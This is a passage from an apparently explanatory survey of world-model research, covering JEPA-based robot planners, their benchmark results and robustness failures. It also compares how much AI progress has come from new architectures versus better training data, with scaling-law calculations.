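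Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated robot arm with two joints, using images of 64 × 64 pixels and embeddings of two numbers. They measured recovery with $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear fit explains. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and a negative value means the fit predicts worse than always guessing the average.

When they drew the poses from a Gaussian, as the theorem requires, $R^2$ reached 0.95. They also trained encoders on frames from 10,000 episodes in which a trained controller moved the arm towards targets. The results then depended on how far apart the paired frames were:

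| Frames apart | Embedding from angles | Shoulder from embedding | Wrist from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

With goal-directed data, the joint angles never explained more than half of the variance in the embedding, yet the embedding often contained a good deal of information about each joint. These encoders had therefore learned much of the arm's state but distorted it.

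The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of goal-directed training data. Klindt and colleagues scored all the encoders on Gaussian poses, so those trained on the controller's data also faced an unfamiliar mix of poses. The controller's data broke several of the theorem's conditions at once, and the experiment can't separate their effects. For instance, the wrist spent much of its time near its two limits, and the shoulder sometimes turned past half a circle, where different angles produce the same image.

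They also drew straight lines between start and goal embeddings and looked up the nearest image at each point. With the encoder trained on Gaussian poses, the arm's path was about as direct as one planned from the true angles. The encoder trained on goal-directed data gave longer paths. This tests the geometry a planner would rely on, but the arm didn't carry out any actions. The identifiability theorem also doesn't cover learning the effects of actions, so a model could recover the current state perfectly and still predict the result of an action badly.

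For pretraining, Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles an even random walk. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's original argument for world models, that machines should learn mostly by watching because trials in the real world are expensive and dangerous. Recordings of people and robots at work mostly show purposeful movement, the kind of data that produced the distorted embeddings.

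## World models: what JEPA and its generative rivals have shown

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta built V-JEPA 2, a JEPA for video, to test at large scale whether a machine can learn mostly by watching. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a predictor of the effects of a robot's actions.

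### Learning from internet video

The first stage applies I-JEPA's method to video, hiding parts of a clip instead of parts of an image. Each token covers 16 × 16 pixels over two frames, and the largest encoder has about a billion parameters.

To find out what the encoder had learned, Assran and colleagues froze it and trained small classifiers on its output. Accuracy was 77.3 per cent on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements such as pushing or lifting an object. On Epic-Kitchens-100, which tests predicting what a cook will do next, the model's five best guesses had a recall of 39.7 per cent, a relative improvement of 44 per cent over the previous best model. When combined with a language model, the encoder also answered questions about videos well, scoring 84.0 per cent on PerceptionTest.

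Predicting embeddings therefore produces useful features for video. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, and processing video of a cook doesn't require a model to predict what its own actions would change.

### Planning with a robot arm

For the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on clips from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a robot arm remotely. Each four-second clip came with the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand, so the program could calculate each action as the change in these values from one frame to the next. The clips had no task labels or rewards, and they included failed attempts.

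The team then used the model to control robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, without collecting any data there. The planner received a picture of the goal, used the model to compare candidate actions, and planned again after each step. In three tests of reaching for a point, the hand ended within 4 cm of it.

Handling objects was harder for V-JEPA 2-AC, which picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80 per cent of attempts and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a robot model that imitates recorded behaviour, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Octo was trained on more robot data, with over a million recordings in pretraining and then the whole Droid dataset, while V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000 recordings. Each laboratory ran only ten trials per task, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

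However, people had already divided the pick-and-place task into stages for the planner. They supplied two pictures as intermediate goals, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination, and the program switched between pictures after a fixed number of steps. The model therefore had to plan only short movements. The team also had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

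Assran and colleagues also compared V-JEPA 2-AC with Cosmos, a video generator with 7 billion parameters that Nvidia had trained on 20 million hours of video. They fine-tuned Cosmos on Droid to predict the results of actions. In one laboratory, planning an action took four minutes with Cosmos and 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC, although V-JEPA 2-AC examined ten times as many candidates. Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task there, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and half of those with the box.

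This is strong evidence that generating video is a slow way to plan one action at a time, but weaker evidence that a generative model represents the scene less well. Cosmos was so slow that only a few candidate actions could be evaluated at each step. Assran and colleagues also believed they were the first to try controlling a robot with it, so nobody had yet worked out how to do it well.

### Small models trained from scratch

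*LeWorldModel* is much smaller, with about 5 million parameters in its encoder and 10 million in its predictor, and it trains in a few hours on one GPU. The model learns from recordings of a single task, with no pretraining on other video.

LeWorldModel can plan up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which uses a large pretrained image encoder. DINO-WM represents each patch of an image with its own embedding, while LeWorldModel uses one embedding for the whole image, so its predictor processes about 200 times fewer tokens. Linear classifiers could recover physical quantities from LeWorldModel's embeddings, and its prediction error rose on physically impossible events.

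In May 2026, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, including LeCun, published *stable-worldmodel*, a shared set of tasks, models and planners meant to make results like these comparable. They point out that at least five recent papers each used their own implementation of the same planning algorithm, which makes it hard to tell whether better results come from the model or the code. They tested five methods on two simulated tasks. In Push-T, a small disc pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

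| Model | How it chooses actions | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | plans with a JEPA trained from scratch | 94% | 72% |
| PLDM | plans with an earlier JEPA trained from scratch | 78% | 62% |
| DINO-WM | plans with a pretrained image encoder | 92% | 86% |
| GCBC | imitates recorded actions, without a world model | 75% | 84% |
| TD-MPC2 | plans with a world model that also predicts rewards | 12% | 4% |

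LeWorldModel and DINO-WM perform about equally well on Push-T, given 50 trials per score. On Cube, simple imitation beat both JEPAs trained from scratch. TD-MPC2 does well when it can practise during training. Maes and colleagues suspect that when it learns from fixed recordings instead, it picks unfamiliar actions whose results its world model predicts badly.

The scores on Cube may also be too high. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, found that a robot that doesn't move passes the original test in 42.7 per cent of short episodes. The test checks only whether the cube is close to its target, and in many recordings the cube hardly moves within 25 steps. If the same share applies to the scores above, LeWorldModel solved only about half of the episodes in which doing nothing would fail. Fu and colleagues added a check on the position of the robot's hand, which cut the motionless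 robot's pass rate to 2.7 per cent.

### Changing the scene

Maes and colleagues' main finding is that the planners quickly failed under unfamiliar conditions. All the models had trained on skilled play of Push-T. The researchers first took the starting positions and goals from recordings of random behaviour instead, then also changed one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates for some of these changes.

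| Condition | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled recordings, normal scene | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Random recordings, normal scene | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Random, new background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Random, new disc colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Random, new block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Random, new disc size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Random, new disc shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
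| Random, new block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Random, target marker moved | 32% | 18% | 4% |

Tech Times described the 50.8 per cent as performance under clean conditions, but that figure already reflects the change to random recordings. LeWorldModel fell from 94 per cent on the normal test to 6 per cent on random recordings with a new background colour.

The models failed in different ways. DINO-WM lost most of its performance when the recordings changed, but new colours for the disc and block then made almost no further difference, perhaps because its encoder had been pretrained on a wide range of images. The two JEPAs trained from scratch did better with random recordings but were very sensitive to colour. LeWorldModel still worked when the background was close to white or shifted towards green, the colour of the target marker, but failed with strong reds, blues and purples. Maes and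 colleagues suspect it had learned particular contrasts between objects and background instead of the geometry of the task.

Adding small squares as visual distractions had a similar effect. Planners tolerated a few, then got worse rapidly.

Prediction error rose in unfamiliar conditions, but its range was largely the same for successful and failed plans, so a developer couldn't use a model's loss to tell which plans would work. An error's effect on a plan may depend less on its size than on which part of the embedding it affects.

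*Tech Times* connects these failures to the theorem of Klindt and colleagues, which implies that goal-directed training data can distort an embedding. That could help explain the drop from skilled to random recordings, which contain different positions and movements. The theorem explains the colour results less well, because it concerns how the hidden variables are distributed, and these models had never seen the new colours.

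The test covers only one simple simulated game, and the models were trained on a single appearance of it. Training on varied colours might remove much of the problem. The test didn't include V-JEPA 2 or any video generator. The results therefore show that these planners are brittle, but not that predicting embeddings makes them so.

### Combining a world model with a policy

LeWorldModel's planner starts with random action sequences. In its standard setting, it tries 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, improving them as it goes, for a total of 9,000 per plan. Most of these are useless when a robot has to grip a tool or use two arms together.

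LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues published in October 2026, learns which actions are plausible along with their consequences. It has about 17 million parameters. One encoder feeds two outputs: a world model that predicts the embedding five steps ahead, and a policy that proposes the next ten actions. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$$

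where the first term is the error of the predicted embedding, the second is the error of the policy, and the third prevents collapse.

The policy learns by flow matching. The program mixes a recorded action $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the action:

$$A^{(s)} = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,A, \qquad \text{target} = A - \epsilon$$

For an action of 2 and noise of −1, the halfway mixture is 0.5 and the target is 3. To propose an action, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in eight small steps. Different noise can lead to different actions, so if half the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy can propose either route. A network trained to predict a single action would average the two routes and steer into the obstacle.

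Planning then works as follows:

1. The policy proposes actions for many candidate plans.
2. The world model predicts where the first five actions of each would lead, and the policy continues from there until the plans are long enough.
3. The program adjusts every plan by gradient descent to bring its predicted end closer to the goal.
4. The robot carries out the first five actions of the best plan, and the process starts again.

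Fu and colleagues report that LeWAM had an average success rate of 93.5 per cent on ten simulated tasks, compared with 50.9 per cent for LeWorldModel. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, LeWAM averaged 89.7 per cent and LeWorldModel 28.6. In Transport, where two robot arms pass an object, LeWAM succeeded in 83.3 per cent of trials and LeWorldModel in 2.8. LeWAM also planned about 32 times faster, taking roughly 20 milliseconds per plan.

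Success fell when the goal was further away. The table shows results for goals 25 and 100 steps ahead.

| Task | Duration of 100 steps | LeWAM, 25 steps | LeWorldModel, 25 steps | LeWAM, 100 steps | LeWorldModel, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 10 seconds | 94.7% | 68.7% | 43.3% | 2.7% |
| Cube | 5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 82.0% | 4.0% |
| Scene (drawer, window and buttons) | 5 seconds | 82.7% | 44.7% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
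| Puzzle (buttons that affect one another) | 5 seconds | 74.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |

At 100 steps, LeWAM averages 46.2 per cent and LeWorldModel 10.9. This is a large improvement, but "long-horizon" here means five to ten seconds of movement. Both models failed the Puzzle task, which depends most on working out the right order of actions. LeWorldModel's 68.7 per cent on Push-T is well below the 94 per cent in *stable-worldmodel*. Fu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on recordings of less skilled behaviour and chose starting points differently, so scores from separate papers aren't comparable.

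### What prediction adds to the policy

A central question in the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) is whether predicted futures improve control in contact-rich settings, in unfamiliar conditions and over long periods. LeWAM's results partly answer it, because its policy can also act without planning. On four tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials. Planning with the world model added 14.7 percentage points on Push-T, but much of LeWAM's lead over LeWorldModel probably comes from learning to imitate good actions.

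Joint training may improve the policy even when the robot doesn't plan. When Fu and colleagues replaced the jointly trained encoder with a frozen, pretrained one, the policy's success rate dropped from 86.7 per cent to between 75.8 and 79.0.

On real robots, LeWAM did about as well as existing methods. Fu and colleagues ran 30 trials for each of three tasks, with only the policy choosing the actions:

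| Method | Pick and place a T-shaped block | Push-T | Stack rolls of tape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy (imitation only) | 19 | 16 | 0 | 38.9% |
| π0.5 (pretrained robot model) | 14 | 3 | 9 | 28.9% |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 35.6% |
| LeWAM trained from scratch | 16 | 8 | 6 | 33.3% |

V-JEPA 2.1, a March 2026 successor to V-JEPA 2, was designed to give better features for individual parts of a picture. Its pretraining on large amounts of video made almost no difference in these trials, with 32 successes in 90 attempts compared with 30 for the encoder trained from scratch. The difference from Diffusion Policy is also small enough to be due to chance. LeWAM needed about one-thirteenth as much arithmetic per inference as π0.5, but at least as much as Diffusion Policy.

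In its robot trials, V-JEPA 2-AC planned with its world model in new surroundings, whereas LeWAM learned each task from demonstrations on the same robot and didn't plan. A JEPA trained from scratch that plans reliably on a real robot would need to combine what the two sets of trials showed.

### World models that generate pictures

*World Models* (2026), another survey, describes JEPA as a move from generative to predictive learning. Generative world models also predict, but they can turn their predictions back into pictures, so people can inspect the predictions and agents can practise inside them.

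Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned a model of Minecraft from recorded play, then trained a policy by reinforcement learning inside the model's predictions, without playing the real game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, though it succeeded in less than 1 per cent of attempts. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which makes it a far longer task than any the JEPA planners attempted. The comparison isn't direct, because Dreamer 4 learned from rewards for reaching milestones, while LeWorldModel and LeWAM use no rewards.

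Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates an environment from a written description. A user can move through it in real time, at 24 frames per second, for a few minutes. Such a model could supply an almost unlimited variety of environments for training agents. Genie 3 doesn't choose actions itself, so its results provide little evidence about planning. To do the same job, a JEPA would need a separate decoder to turn its embeddings into pictures.

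Generative models can also avoid some of the computation that made Cosmos so slow. Fu and colleagues describe Fast-WAM, a 2026 robot model that learns by predicting both video and actions but doesn't generate video when it controls the robot. Developers can therefore train a model to predict pixels without having it generate them for every decision. This weakens the planning-speed argument for JEPA, but not LeCun's objection that learning to predict unpredictable detail wastes training compute.

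None of these results compares the two approaches on equal terms. V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos differed in size, training video and number of candidate plans. Dreamer 4 and Genie 3 do different tasks from the JEPAs. The comparison of I-JEPA with the masked autoencoder was fairer because the encoders were the same size, but it tested image recognition, not planning. A fair test of planning would train both kinds of predictor on the same recordings with the same compute, give them the same planner and time limit, and then change the scene as Maes and colleagues did.

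### Predicting the meaning of text

JEPA has had less effect on language, where next-token prediction already works well and the set of possible outputs is finite. *VL-JEPA*, by Chen, Shukor and colleagues (2025), applies it to questions about images and video. While an ordinary vision-language model learns to produce the exact words of an answer, VL-JEPA predicts the answer's embedding, which a small decoder turns into words only when needed. "She cuts the bread" and "The woman is slicing a loaf" share few words, but their embeddings should be close, so the model doesn't have to learn which wording an annotator chose.

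In a controlled comparison with the same vision encoder and training data, VL-JEPA did better than a token-predicting model with half as many trainable parameters as that model. This is some of the cleanest evidence for predicting embeddings. But the models were tested on describing clips and naming actions, which take short answers whose exact wording hardly matters. In a proof or a program, one wrong symbol can make the whole answer wrong, and two texts with nearly the same embedding may not be equally correct.

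*LLM-JEPA*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), keeps next-token prediction and adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \lambda\, d\left(\mathrm{Pred}(s_{\text{text}}),\, s_{\text{code}}\right)$$

The second term applies when the training data contain two versions of the same content, such as the request "find lines that contain a digit" and the regular expression, or search pattern, that does this. The model learns to predict the pattern's embedding from the request's, and $d$ measures the distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero report better results than with the token loss alone. The method needs such pairs, which most text doesn't provide, and the model still writes its answers one token at a time.

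A later audit, *Representation Without Reward*, casts doubt on gains of this kind. It tested 22 auxiliary objectives on turning text into regular expressions, and none gave an improvement that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Without correction, if 22 useless methods each had an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, there would be a 68 per cent chance that at least one did. A single task can't rule out benefits elsewhere, and strict correction can hide small real effects. But text-to-regex supplies the paired data that LLM-JEPA needs, so the task should have favoured it.

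### The gap in scale

The JEPAs in these tests are far smaller than frontier language models. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly 190,000 times as many. V-JEPA 2 has about 1.3 billion, including its robot predictor, so K3 is still about 2,000 times larger.

The gap in training compute is also large. Assran and colleagues estimated that training their largest encoder at full resolution would take about 60 years on a single A100 processor. They cut this by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years, by starting with shorter, smaller clips. At an A100's peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second, seven years comes to about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and the actual figure is lower because training runs below peak speed. By the $6ND$ approximation, K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would use that much compute on about 110 billion tokens, while developers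 train large language models on trillions.

It's hard to predict what a JEPA would gain from similar resources. In V-JEPA 2, growing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.5 points. Using eleven times as many videos added one point. Together with longer training and higher resolution, these changes raised the average from 84.2 to 88.2 per cent, which removed a quarter of the errors. The gains were steady but covered a narrow range, and the tests measured recognition rather than planning. Maes and colleagues consider it an open question whether world models follow scaling laws like those of language models.

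LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and now has money to investigate this at his own company, AMI Labs. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to *Tech Times*, and its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected to need about a year to produce something usable in real products.

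## How much past progress came from new architectures

The Transformer displaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in language modelling. Researchers have since tried to measure how much that change contributed to AI progress, which provides a comparison for the Transformer's proposed successors.

The compute-equivalent gain measures a new method's contribution as the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs $10^{20}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, the gain is 4.

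### Constant gains and gains that grow

The gain can depend on the size of the training run. Take the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor $E$ in the scaling law. Suppose it is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old method and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one, where $C$ is training compute. If the new method matches the old one with $G$ times less compute, then

$$b\left(\frac{C}{G}\right)^{-\beta} = a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad G(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

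If the two exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the new method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. Even a small improvement is valuable, because loss falls slowly with compute. With exponents of 0.093, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 5 per cent has a gain of 1.7.

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the gain grows with compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found this pattern when they compared LSTMs with Transformers. Their fitted curves for the reducible loss are $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM and $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ for the Transformer, which gives

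$$G(C) \approx 0.00024\;C^{\,0.28}$$

An LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP therefore uses about 7 times as much compute as an equally good Transformer, and one trained with $10^{18}$ FLOP uses about 26 times as much.

In this formula, $C$ is the LSTM's budget. If $C$ is the Transformer's budget instead, the gain is larger for the same value of $C$, because the LSTM that matches the Transformer needs a much larger budget, where the two curves are further apart. A Transformer trained with $10^{18}$ FLOP has a gain of about 91. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2023 fit their curves only if $C$ is the Transformer's budget.

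### From the LSTM to the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to about 29 million. They trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

The team also tested smaller changes, including newer activation functions, position signals, normalisation methods and optimizers. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Going by the separate tests, a Transformer without four of the newer components should have needed 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Its fitted scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so Gundlach and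 colleagues treat the gains from these changes as constant across scales.

They then extended the curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of the compute behind a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain | Grows with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% | yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | yes |
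| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% | no |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% | |

The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88 per cent of the total gain, with shares calculated from logarithms because successive gains multiply. The second change is the move from Kaplan's recommended balance between parameters and data to Chinchilla's. Following Kaplan's advice wastes little compute at the scale of his experiments but more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed it, although for many models nobody outside the laboratory knows whether they did.

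The total is extrapolated far beyond the range of the experiments. A gain of 3,360 means that an LSTM would need about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match a model trained with the 2023 budget. That is more than 400 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the study, which used about $10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ approximation. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25 per cent smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

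The LSTMs had only one recurrent layer. Two layers did worse in these experiments, but researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than Transformers, so better tuning could narrow the gap. The models were also so small that embeddings made up most of their parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of width 384, the embedding table holds about 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. Embedding parameters had already distorted Kaplan's fits to small models, and they could affect these exponents too.

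The experiments may also have held the Transformer back by training all the models on sequences of only 128 tokens, since Kaplan and colleagues had linked the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is therefore fairly good, but the figure of 352 is very uncertain.

### Why the reference model matters

When a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model serves as the reference. If developers invented nothing after the mixture-of-experts Transformer but trained it with 4.1 times more compute each year, the historical trend for notable models, its gain over the LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer would stay at a factor of two, so progress measured against that model would be zero.

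Both figures are correct. The larger the training run, the more compute a Transformer saves over an LSTM of equal performance, even without any new inventions. In a statistical model that uses only calendar time to explain progress, those growing savings would look like a steady stream of inventions.

The example assumes that mixtures of experts give a constant twofold gain, a figure Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies. More recent scaling laws predict that the advantage of these models over ordinary Transformers also grows with compute. If so, progress would appear positive against either reference, but the rates would still differ.

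### The 22,000-fold estimate

Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a much-cited estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, doubling in efficiency about every eight months. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which analysed hundreds of published models. That paper attributes a roughly 60-fold gain to the Transformer, similar to the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2017 budgets. The two papers' estimates of the total gain differ by a factor of 6.5, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

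The older estimate relies on strong assumptions. In a later newsletter article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that his team assumed that efficiency grew exponentially and was equal across laboratories at any given date. But laboratories with more compute may also have had better methods, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Ho accepts that this objection could be devastating, since efficiency might really have grown as much as nine times more slowly than his team estimated.

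Ho is also cautious about the new explanation. The LSTM experiments cover only small compute budgets, and scale dependence might change at larger ones. Capabilities also improved during a recent year in which training compute grew little, and scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that improvement. He thinks better data are a more likely cause.

### Better data or better models

Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He points to Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes the gap almost entirely to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the skills that benchmarks test. To find out where the gains come from, he suggests training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using equal compute.

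Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*. They combined seven model recipes with seven public datasets, mostly one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

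At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. These gains overlap, so together they come to less than their product of 44. Patel and Han put the combined gain at 1.57 per year, or about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among their smaller changes.

The 3.7 figure covers optimizers, initialisation and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture. It excludes any gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the main source of progress in Gundlach and colleagues' study, because every recipe from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 uses a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one dataset, so they could not have found a gain from better data, the main source of progress in the other study.

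The two studies also measured success differently. A dataset with many clear explanations of school science may help a model answer multiple-choice questions without helping it predict unrelated web pages. The data would then raise benchmark scores a lot but reduce loss only a little. Both studies cover changes to the Transformer since its introduction, and both found modest gains from them.

Patel and Han's split may not hold for frontier models. They suggest that small models benefit more from filtering because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Larger models need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the remaining text many times. Much research on model design also aims to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that small runs can't show. The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes at $10^{19}$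 FLOP, but it doesn't establish the balance at a million times that compute.

### Do newer architectures have better exponents?

Published comparisons of linear and hybrid language models with Transformers have mostly found lower loss but about the same exponent.

The largest of these studies concerns xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that stores its past in a matrix of fixed size. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters. At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than a Llama-style Transformer across nearly five orders of magnitude. But its exponents were 0.046 to 0.047, compared with 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer, so there is no sign that its lead grows with compute. (These exponents are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues partly because Beck and colleagues didn't subtract a floor from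 the loss.)

Both architectures used a training recipe developed for xLSTM, which may have favoured it. xLSTM's advantage grew with the length of the training sequences, because attention takes up more of the Transformer's compute on longer sequences. A developer who lengthens the context while scaling up could therefore see a growing gain from xLSTM, even if the two architectures have equal scaling exponents at any fixed context length.

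*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the most careful comparisons of hybrids with other architectures. The researchers trained Transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models, and hybrids with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer, using the same data and optimizer settings at sizes from about 60 million to one billion parameters. The fitted scaling exponents were statistically indistinguishable.

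When the team fixed all exponents at 0.22, the hybrid had a clearly lower coefficient for data, 83.7 compared with 94.9 for the Transformer. If everything else were equal, the hybrid would reach the same loss with about 1.8 times fewer tokens at every scale:

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's saving in tokens would rise from 1.3-fold at one billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection relies on a fit with free exponents, and the confidence intervals for those exponents are wide and largely overlap. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, the fit predicts a loss 0.042 lower for the hybrid, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The data therefore support a roughly constant gain better than a growing one.

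A full-scale run supports a gain of about this size. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, with nearly the same recipe as their earlier model Olmo 3. The hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5 times. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it needed 49 per cent fewer tokens to match Olmo 3. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers already used sliding windows, so the result shows the benefit of replacing those windows with Gated DeltaNet, not of replacing full attention.

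Results from other comparisons are similar. The hybrids in *Every Attention Matters* (2025) had lower fitted loss curves than a model with only softmax attention, and a version with seven linear layers per softmax layer did well at high compute budgets. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports similar power laws for linear and softmax attention in image encoders. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain for Kimi K3, but that is a single figure for several changes combined, so we can't tell from it whether the gain grows with compute.

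There is less evidence of this kind for sparse attention. DeepSeek's closest comparison with full attention used models of a single size, so it can't be used to estimate an exponent. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that restricting attention to selected parts of the input raised the training exponent by a factor of 1.39. That would be a huge improvement in a language model, but the result may not apply there because recommendation systems learn from different data and have a different objective.

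### Changes to the Transformer itself

Two claims of a better exponent for language models come from modified Transformers. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, tested 2-simplicial attention, in which each query scores pairs of earlier tokens instead of single ones. The computation needed to score every pair grows with the cube of the input length, so they restricted the pairs to a window and used the method in every fourth layer.

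Roy and colleagues report exponents for model size that are 7 to 20 per cent higher than a standard Transformer's on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding. But each exponent comes from only three models. The smallest, with one billion active parameters, beat the Transformer on only one test, and by a negligible margin, which steepens the fitted lines. Between the second and third sizes, the new method's advantage shrank on two of the four tests. They also compared models with equal parameters and training tokens, not equal compute, so their results don't give a compute-equivalent gain.

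The second claim has better support. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tuned each design separately and compared them over a hundredfold range of compute. They tested two changes:

- A boundary operator rescales the vectors passing between groups of layers and adds back the output of the first group. In ordinary Transformers, these vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, so later layers have less and less influence on them.
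- Model growth starts training with a shallower network, then copies its middle layers partway through and trains the copies separately. The model therefore spends less compute on depth early in training, when it may not yet be able to use it.

The boundary operator alone had a gain of 1.12 at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 1.25 at $10^{20}$. Adding model growth raised these gains to 1.30 and 1.55. Chen and colleagues then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with both changes, using eight times the largest budget in their original fits, and its loss was slightly below the fitted curve. They estimate a gain of 1.8 at that budget and project 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. However, they didn't train an ordinary Transformer at the larger budget, so both figures rely on extrapolating the Transformer's curve.

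Chen and colleagues' gain grows much less with compute than the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. A hundredfold increase in the older method's compute multiplies Chen and colleagues' gain by about 1.2 and, in Gundlach and colleagues' fits, multiplies the Transformer's gain by about 3.6. Both of Chen and colleagues' changes also keep softmax attention, so a lab could adopt them without replacing the Transformer.

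Their experiments show how easily tuning can change the answer. When they trained the boundary-operator model with the ordinary Transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent disappeared. The opposite error is just as possible. If the Transformer's settings suit small models but not large ones, a new architecture would appear to scale better than it does.

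## Would a new architecture speed up or slow down AI progress?

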